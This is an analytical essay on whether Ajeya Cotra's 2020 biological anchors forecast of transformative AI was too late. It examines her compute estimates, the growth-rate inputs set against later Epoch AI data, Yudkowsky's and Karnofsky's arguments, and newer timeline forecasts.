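# Did the 2020 Biological Anchors Report Help or Mislead AI Safety Strategy?

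## What the report forecast and why it mattered

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points (the "biological anchors"), and then worked out when somebody could afford that much. She estimated a 50% chance that TAI would arrive by about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s". "Timelines" is the field's word for a person's probabilities about when AI will reach a given level.

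### Who wanted the forecast

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes grants across several causes, including AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In his 2022 review of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety. The report's forecast could therefore affect many grants if the foundation's staff believed it.

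Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. Cotra's project was partly a check on that estimate. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, she said the most important question was whether someone could make a good case that the probability of TAI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If so, the foundation would put more into AI risk relative to its other causes. It could also spend in a more "opinionated" way, because it might already know which institutions would build TAI and what kind of model they would use.

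Filan asked Cotra what would have happened if she had found a plausible story for TAI arriving in 40 to 80 years but no sooner. Cotra thought that would have changed Open Philanthropy's priorities more. The foundation would have talked less about AI and leaned towards projects that take a generation to produce results, such as work with high-school students or long campaigns to influence political parties. So its decision depended on the early end of the forecast. Cotra trusted the median most, the year by which she thought TAI was 50% likely, but she told Filan that the foundation cared more about the early tail.

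In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others predicted that human-level AI would arrive once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early, because owning such a computer does not give you the program to run on it, and searching for that program is the expensive part. She also thought people had split into two camps, one expecting AI very soon and the other expecting it in 70 years, when the evidence justified a single wide spread of dates between them.

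### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky had defined TAI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares such definitions, fairly objects that it is "far from obvious" what a change on that scale would amount to. The definition could also be confused with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that, as Open Philanthropy noted, people typically use to mean something much smaller.

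Cotra defined TAI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, expressed the same definition as growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year. The definition avoids arguments about whether a machine has feelings, or whether TAI will be one program or thousands. But it doesn't describe a specific system whose cost a forecaster could estimate.

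For her calculation, Cotra narrowed transformative AI (TAI) to a single trained model, something like the language model GPT-3 but far more capable, with copies at work throughout the economy. She pictured a virtual human who could do any remote job about as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. She forecast the year when training such a model would become affordable, which can differ from the year TAI arrives. TAI could come sooner if specialised systems did the job together, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or training environments.

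### The calculation

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and began by estimating how many a developer would need using 2020 methods. Her main approach started from an estimate by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, that a human brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). His central argument is that the brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP.

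Cotra raised this by one order of magnitude, to 1e16. She reasoned that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's, but that a transformative model would not need every ability a person has, which lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

Running a model is cheap next to training it. For training she multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of the model's experience) × (seconds of experience per data point) × (number of data points)

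The number of data points grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Cotra estimated the number of parameters at about 3e14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the middle quantity, the effective horizon length, which is the time a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction can be checked after a single word. A program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a model attempting a hard maths problem might work for an hour. For evolution, the feedback comes once in an animal's lifetime. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three cases, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. These are the three "neural network"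 anchors, and three more come from other biological comparisons.

| Anchor | Assumption behind it | Median need with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes what one brain computes while growing up, with a large allowance for cruder methods | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale model can learn from feedback that comes within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
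| Genome | The model runs at brain scale but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-scale model needs feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-scale model needs feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

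Some of this arithmetic is very rough, as Cotra acknowledged. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 1e16 seconds by 1e25 FLOP per second, a rate that assumes 1e21 creatures alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years comes to 1e24 FLOP. She raised that a thousandfold, in part because models need far more examples than people do. GPT-3's training text, for instance, amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading.

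She then gave no probability to TAI requiring less than 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program built by the AI company DeepMind, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She argued that if that much compute, or a little more, were enough for TAI, some company would already have built it. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to the 1e28 in the table.

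Cotra chose the weights by judgement. They add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, in which case she assumed no TAI this century. She told Filan that almost all the criticism she had received by 2021 concerned the weights. When she tried equal weights for every anchor, the median hardly moved, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different. That is awkward because those were the years the foundation cared about.

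Cotra also expected researchers to keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate for TAI, a halving every two to three years with a limit on the total reduction, because progress is easier in a field that people already understand well.

The report also forecast how much computation a developer could buy. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and eventually level off. She expected the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, with spending on the largest run then doubling every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

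The forecast date is when the falling cost of the required computation meets the rising budget for it. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, required 3e34 FLOP in 2020. That would have cost $300,000 trillion, many times all the wealth in the world. If the FLOP required and the price of each FLOP both halve every two and a half years, the cost drops to about $4.6 trillion by 2040, still far above a budget of about $180 billion. By 2045 the cost is about $290 billion, and the budget has reached its cap of roughly $400 billion. On these round numbers, the two meet around 2044. Cotra used probability distributions for the FLOP needed instead of a single figure, so her result is a curve spread over the century.

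### The dates and the caveats

The model's output was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Alexander and others quote the unrounded 2052.

Her own probabilities were 18% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. She thought a reasonable person might defend anything from 2% to 45% for 2036, and a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2090. She expected the model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, because of unforeseen obstacles, and to underestimate it for distant decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she remembered the 2036 figure as roughly 15%. By then she had moved her median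 to 2040, as Rose Hadshar of the Forecasting Research Institute recorded.

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019, just after the release of GPT-2, and July 2020, just after that of GPT-3. She posted the draft on the forum LessWrong that September, warning that it was "a work in progress" and did not represent the foundation's "institutional view". The project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but she asked readers not to take it as either man's opinion. She also asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter.

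Cotra's draft report filled four long documents. Epoch AI judged in 2022 that few people had read all of it, but thought its results had probably strongly influenced many AI safety researchers. Most readers had to rely on summaries. Karnofsky summarized it for the general public in *Forecasting transformative AI* and called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of. He gave its median as about 2055 and stressed that transformative AI was likely this century under nearly every version of the calculation.

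People still disagree about how the forecast affected the field. Critics say its median date, thirty years away, encouraged complacency and favoured slow research when much less time remained. The best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. He expected AI sooner and rejected the whole method of reasoning from biology. Defenders reply that Cotra rightly put trends in computing power at the centre of the discussion, and that she made transformative AI within this century a subject people could take seriously. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing the boom that came from training ever larger models, but says that her date for transformative AI "no longer seems plausible".

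## How late the forecast was and which inputs caused it

Alexander says the report's date was about twenty years too late because the report assumed growth rates that were too low. The date is the year when developers can afford the computation that TAI requires, so it depends on how fast their resources grow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumed rates with more recent data. The comparison comes from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which checked a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson against figures from Epoch AI.

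### Assumed and measured growth

Each number below is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Length of the training run | left out | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.4 | 10.7 |

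The last row is the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrated the idea by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If algorithms improved threefold each year, it would be worth about 240.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4 times a year. Crox gives similar totals, about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 in Epoch's data.

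The table's spending comparison is a little unfair to Cotra. She forecast the cost of a whole training run at rental prices, so her figure already included the extra rent for longer runs. The like-for-like comparison is 1.4 against 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.5, which is also Crox's figure for the yearly growth in spending. The 1.4 also applies only after 2025, when she expected spending to double every two years.

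Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before 2025. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her guess that some company would finish a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020. To rise from there to $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to more than double every year. A commenter on Crox's post cites Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. Cotra's spending forecast up to 2025 was therefore about right or somewhat high.

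### From growth rates to a date

GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor, the most heavily weighted, requires 3e34. The gap is 11 orders of magnitude, and if growth is steady, the time needed to close it is

years = 11 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2.4 | 29 | 2049 |
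| Cotra's, with Epoch's algorithmic progress | 5.5 | 15 | 2035 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's spending, prices and run length | 4.6 | 17 | 2037 |
| All of Epoch's | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

Algorithmic progress is the largest single error here. Correcting it alone removes 14 of the 18 years.

Cotra's model also assumed that spending would jump by 2025, which puts its medium-horizon date at about 2044 instead of 2049. Changing only her rate of algorithmic progress, to threefold a year, moves the date to about 2032. That supports Alexander's claim that correcting one number would have brought the report very close to current forecasts.

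However, Cotra also limited how far algorithms could ever improve. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) copied out her assumptions for each anchor. For the medium-horizon anchor, the compute requirement halves every two years but falls by at most three orders of magnitude. The limit is two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and five for evolution, because she thought anchors with lower requirements left less room for improvement.

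If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it reaches the limit of three orders of magnitude in a little over six years, by 2026. After that, only bigger budgets and cheaper chips can close the gap, and the forecast moves back to about 2044. The faster rate changes almost nothing unless the limit is also removed. When Hadshar put other people's forecasts into Cotra's spreadsheet, lengthening the halving time for algorithms from 1.6 years to 2.7 also barely changed the result.

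That limit would be hard to defend today because it implies that algorithmic progress is about to stop. In Crox's central scenario, progress slows, but algorithmic efficiency still more than doubles every year in the early 2030s.

Growth of 10.7 times a year probably can't last either. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, and should reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further stops being worthwhile. Crox projects that growth in physical computation will slow from about 4 times a year to 2.5 by 2030, when the data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects energy to become a constraint at around 1e29 FLOP, and the 11-year path in the table needs slightly more than that. AI chip sales, measured in computing power, are already growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a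 year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A slowdown would have a limited effect on the date because much of the growth has already happened. If, from 2026, physical computation grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and algorithmic efficiency only doubles, the 11 orders of magnitude take 13 years instead of 11, and the date becomes 2033.

### Why the algorithmic input was so low

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which gives the 16-month halving time and means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. They also noted that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its solving time every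 13 months for 21 years.

Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's from 2013, which covered six fields. She didn't examine it closely because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom. Cotra relied instead on Christiano's summary, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

She then slowed the rate further because researchers had been able to aim directly at a well-defined image test but could not do the same for TAI, which nobody had built. She also thought that halving the computation needed for TAI might take separate advances in vision, language and movement. She admitted there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. Of the four main components of her model, she had spent the least time on this one.

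The adjustment accounts for about half of the algorithmic error. With the unadjusted 16-month halving time, the worked example takes 23 years and ends in 2043. Getting from 2043 to the 2035 date requires better data, which hardly existed in 2020.

Alexander thinks the remaining error arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can appear ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings. Cotra had reasoned that a narrow test would overstate the rate of progress, but frontier language models improved faster than the image classifiers had.

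Cotra was not unusual in this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the same image test. Their median implied a halving time of 1.6 years, or growth of about 1.5 times a year. Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 with that halving time and their slower figures for spending and chip prices.

Evidence of the faster rate was emerging that same year. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, because others, including Epoch's Jaime Sevilla, had told the reader that newer data suggested one year. In December, Epoch published an estimate of nine months.

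More recent estimates are higher still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several. Epoch estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about threefold. These estimates aren't all comparable, since Epoch's figure concerns training computation, for instance, while Gundlach and colleagues worked from prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. Combined with Epoch's figure for growth in physical computation, sixfold gains would close the gap in the worked example in about eight years, by 2028.

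*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) gives a far larger figure for the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Cotra's forecast concerns a model nobody has trained before, so progress at the frontier is more relevant to it. All such figures are uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data, and that some efficiency tricks for one family of models do not work for the next. In his most conservative scenario, he assumes that algorithms improve by only 1.5× a year, not far above Cotra's assumption.

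### The missing feedback from AI research

In the thread that Yudkowsky started, a researcher who broadly defends Open Philanthropy's record agrees that the report's timelines were too long but gives a different main reason, which is that Cotra left out the acceleration AI would cause before TAI arrived. She assumed algorithms would improve at a steady rate, but if AI systems take over part of the research, each improvement helps to produce the next one.

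Davidson added this effect in his 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He starts from the effective compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task. His best guess is that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 10,000 times less. Between those two points, AI takes over more work, including the design of chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster and lets AI take over still more.

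According to Alexander, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reports that Davidson's original settings produce full automation of the economy in 2040. Someone who helped build the model says in Yudkowsky's thread that it existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, about fifteen months after Cotra posted her draft.

Ten years is a large correction, but the missing feedback can't explain most of the forecast's error so far, because it matters mainly once AI does a substantial share of the research. Effective compute was growing at several times Cotra's rate well before that, and Alexander judged in February 2026 that AI's improvement of itself had "barely begun to have effects". Davidson also started from a growth rate almost as low as Cotra's, so his date was late too.

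In Crox's recalculation, replacing the original growth rates with Epoch's moves the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander says Epoch's numbers bring it to 2030, but Crox reached that date only by also lowering the compute requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had put about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Working up from the 2024 systems, Crox got a requirement of about 2e32 FLOP, where Davidson had used 1e36.

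The lower requirement alone gives 2032, and adding the faster growth gives late 2028. Crox's summary date of 2030 averages more and less aggressive scenarios. He thinks the growth correction is uncontroversial and the lower requirement debatable, which seems right, since the 2.5% is little more than an informed guess.

In his central scenario, AI's help with research brings full automation forward by only one or two years, because effective compute is already growing tenfold a year and there is little waiting time left to remove. This fast growth also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated compute requirement. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten delays the forecast by nearly three years at Cotra's growth rate and by about one year at Epoch's.

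### Whether the date is wrong yet

TAI had not arrived by December 2026, but the report's median date of 2050 was still more than 20 years away. The report also gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, so an arrival in 2030 would be surprising under its model but would not strictly refute it. The argument that the median is too late depends on the model's inputs and on how much earlier informed people now expect TAI.

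One defence of Cotra's forecast is that she used a very demanding definition of TAI, based on its effect on economic growth. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in Yudkowsky's thread that a median of about 2050 is still reasonable under that definition, and his own median is about 2045. Forecasts do depend on the definition. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070 but less than 4% to TAI, which their survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year.

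Barnett's point is a better defense of the headline date than of the calculation behind it, which estimates only when training a suitable model becomes affordable. Even if factories, power supplies and laws delayed the economic boom for years after that, Cotra's inputs would still have been too low.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. The new median was about the earliest she had thought defensible in 2020. More recently she told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably beat the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. She thought that a year or two later, such systems might be running the factories that make their own chips.

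Even her short-range forecasts have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her 14 January predictions about software engineering for that year already looked much too conservative a month later.

Other forecasters now give these medians, for several different milestones:

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | December 2025 | TAI, by Cotra's definition | about 2045 |
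| Holden Karnofsky | December 2025 | TAI | about 2031 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | January 2026 | "Strong" AGI | November 2033 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | early 2026 | AI that can replace a leading company's programmers | mid 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | early 2026 | The same | mid 2028 |

Karnofsky gave his figure in Yudkowsky's thread. The Metaculus date comes from Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, and the AI Futures dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

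These forecasts have moved in both directions. The Metaculus date slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Wiblin partly attributes this to the discovery that much of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from giving them more time to think, which is too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. The AI Futures forecasters shortened their timelines in early 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them slightly more.

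The five forecasts in the table are not all independent. AI Futures sets the effective compute that its programming milestone requires and forecasts when developers will reach it, much as Cotra did for TAI, so a flaw in that method would affect both. Only Barnett and Karnofsky forecast the same milestone as Cotra's report. Still, every median except Barnett's is more than fifteen years earlier than hers.

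Yudkowsky told Cotra at the time that her date was too late, but he gave no date of his own, so a commenter in the 2025 thread estimated one from a bet and a remark. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he remarked that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would be in September 2028. Although both were partly jokes, the commenter took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone, and guessed that Cotra's median for the same thing would have been about 2056.

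The commenter put the break-even year at 2037, with Yudkowsky's forecast the better one if such an AI comes earlier and Cotra's if it comes later. The commenter did not explain the choice of year, but it fits a comparison by ratio. The forecasts were 8 and 36 years from 2020, and 17 years is about twice 8 and half of 36. Measuring the error in years would instead put the break-even point around 2042, which favors Yudkowsky more. The commenter gave such an AI a 55% chance of arriving by 2037, and so considered Yudkowsky only very mildly ahead.

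Yudkowsky rejected the exercise. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false and that, if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long. The commenter answered that the bet, the kindergarten remark and his habit of attacking long timelines far more than short ones all implied a date. Karnofsky, who now says Kokotajlo was more correct than he was, found Yudkowsky's statements on timelines "vague and hard to interpret". Cotra has since shortened her timelines, as Yudkowsky's criticism suggested she should. But it is easier to be right about the direction of an error than about a date, so he risked less than she did.

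## Whether the method or only the numbers were at fault

Correcting every growth rate in the worked example moves its date from 2049 to 2031, but the correction is only worth making if the rest of the calculation carries information about AI. If it does, Cotra gave the field a usable tool with some wrong inputs, which people could correct as data came in. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't, so that the corrected date is as uninformative as the original and the report persuaded people by its length and its equations. He set out his reasons in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long essay written as an invented conversation between himself, earlier forecasters and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy.

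### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the computing power, but he thought they knew almost nothing about the other two. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of that law couldn't predict the year of the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum, and combining five different estimates of it wouldn't help.

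Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about how each uses it.

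Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 1e13 operations a second, and he predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Around 2006, as Yudkowsky remembers it, somebody online decided that the right quantity was the computation evolution had spent on producing brains, about 1e43 operations. In his view, Cotra did the same thing with a new quantity, the computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

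Cotra's medium case implies about 1e13 steps of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, on a model with 3e14 parameters. Yudkowsky thought nobody would do this, because thirty years is long enough for several changes of approach and researchers have every incentive to find one that needs less computing. He did not think a steady halving of the computing required could represent such changes. Applied backwards in time, Cotra's rate implied that programmers with 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. In 2006 there was no standard way to turn that much extra computing into better results. The team leading a film-recommendation contest in 2007 averaged 107 models because training one bigger model didn't work.

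Yudkowsky's last objection was that the 2050 forecast in Cotra's 2020 report looked suspicious because it fit "Platt's law", a half-serious rule attributed to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away.

Most of the comments under the essay criticized it, and Astral Codex Ten collected the best of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, answered that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while human effort in AI had grown by only a few, so forecasters should give computing power the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether 1960s-style chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range.

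Christiano had some evidence from chess that a team with a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship on about 50 times less computation than the actual winner used. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent over 1,000 times less. This comparison favours Shulman. But Christiano found software far more important for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs cannot reach that level by scaling up. Cotra's question resembles the 2015 case, since she asked how much computation 2020 methods would need for something no 2020 method could do. She allowed for this by giving a 10% probability that even evolution's computation would not be enough, but it is hard to say whether 10% was close to right.

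### Karnofsky's defence: bounds, not a date

Karnofsky had already written a general defence of the method. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought developers almost certainly would not build TAI by the brute-force route Cotra costed, and that data or training environments might hold them up even if they had the computation. He still found the report useful for ruling dates in or out. By 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", with enough for training runs on models ten times the size of a brain, and they would have had 40 years to solve everything else. He drew these limits from it:

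| TAI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky directly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, about three weeks after the essay. He wrote that Cotra had never assumed deep learning would produce TAI. She had argued that once the brute-force route is affordable, somebody will take it or find a cheaper one, so the date it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when TAI arrives. In his view, the differences between evolution and human research don't refute that argument. If evolution needed a certain amount of computation, he thought human researchers would probably need no more, however differently they worked. A commenter objected that Karnofsky was assuming the point in dispute, which is whether evolution's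 path through the possible designs is evidence about the human one.

Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if power behaved as computation does. AI performance improves steadily with more computation. AI systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly insect-level computation, and they were succeeding at vision and speech just as their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is the best answer to the watts analogy because it rests on an observed relationship and would fail if that relationship did not hold.

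Platt's law turned out to be a weak argument. The line Barnett fitted to past forecasts implied that a 2020 forecast should fall more than 30 years out. When he dropped predictions for dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. Karnofsky said that his own median was 40 years away and that he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 or less. The law also implies that the expected date moves later as time passes, but Cotra's has moved earlier since 2020.

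One problem with the bounding defence is that Cotra didn't present her result as a bound. She discussed reasons her dates might be too late, weighed them against the usual obstacles and delays, and concluded that readers should take the output as a "rough central estimate". Karnofsky's early limit also hasn't held up. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who gave TAI more than a 50% chance by 2036, but by December 2025 his own median was about 2031, which is outside his earlier range. His 2021 view may have been reasonable at the time, since much of the evidence that changed views in the field came later. But the report gave him no good reason to rule out early dates, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned it mainly to learn about those dates.

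### What the years since 2021 have shown

Alexander thinks events went against Yudkowsky's main argument. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he says that the scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's computation and its performance, have mostly held, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate, because deep learning paid off soon. Yudkowsky had in effect argued that either this would happen or, if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find something faster first.

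That is partly fair, but Yudkowsky had also explained what kind of change he would count. He wrote that even a modest improvement within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation worthless if it reduced the computation needed by more than half every two years. His example was better "mixture of experts" training, in which developers train a network in pieces. Researchers now estimate algorithmic gains at about threefold a year, which halves the computation needed roughly every eight months. So he had identified the input that proved wrong. But he mistakenly treated the growth of knowledge as something nobody could graph. Hernandez and Brown had already graphed one useful measure of it in 2020, the falling amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

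He also guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to brain size and trained with 2021 techniques, would level off at about the ability of the future GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but they changed their methods to do it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, meaning one that had learned more from text in the first stage of training. It took this as some evidence that OpenAI now expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described, so his guess remains untested.

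Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up because developers had taught models to reason at length and let them use more computation while answering. A reader replying to Alexander on LessWrong in 2026 argued that this change in method was the shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Cotra's calculation covers only training. Alexander had considered the same development and thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

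One commenter under the LessWrong reply sided with Alexander, arguing that letting models think for longer had given the field about two years of progress almost free but soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter added that reinforcement learning was a thousand to a million times less efficient than pretraining, and had improved quickly partly because developers were starting from almost nothing. By current growth rates, the worked example was 18 years too late. If the two-year figure is about right, reasoning models would explain only two of those years, so the argument over the word "paradigm" matters little here.

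### What the biology contributed

The LessWrong reply also criticized the averaging. Rough multiplication works when each factor is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. The product of five such factors is usually within a factor of five of the right answer. Averaging several estimates also works when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. Neither helps if the process that generates the estimates is unrelated to the subject, even if the errors happen to cancel. The reply's example was the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which is the nervous activity of nematode worms that had no bearing on how humans evolved.

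Alexander argues in defence that they do cancel, and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same median. This is true of the median, but Cotra's own trial with equal weights showed that it is not true of the early years that Open Philanthropy cared about.

How much the anchors matter depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table below gives the results of applying the earlier formula to each anchor's median, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming a constant growth rate.

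| Anchor | Median need (FLOP) | Year reached at Cotra's growth (2.4× a year) | Year reached at Epoch's growth (10.7× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2040 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2058 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2066 | 2037 |

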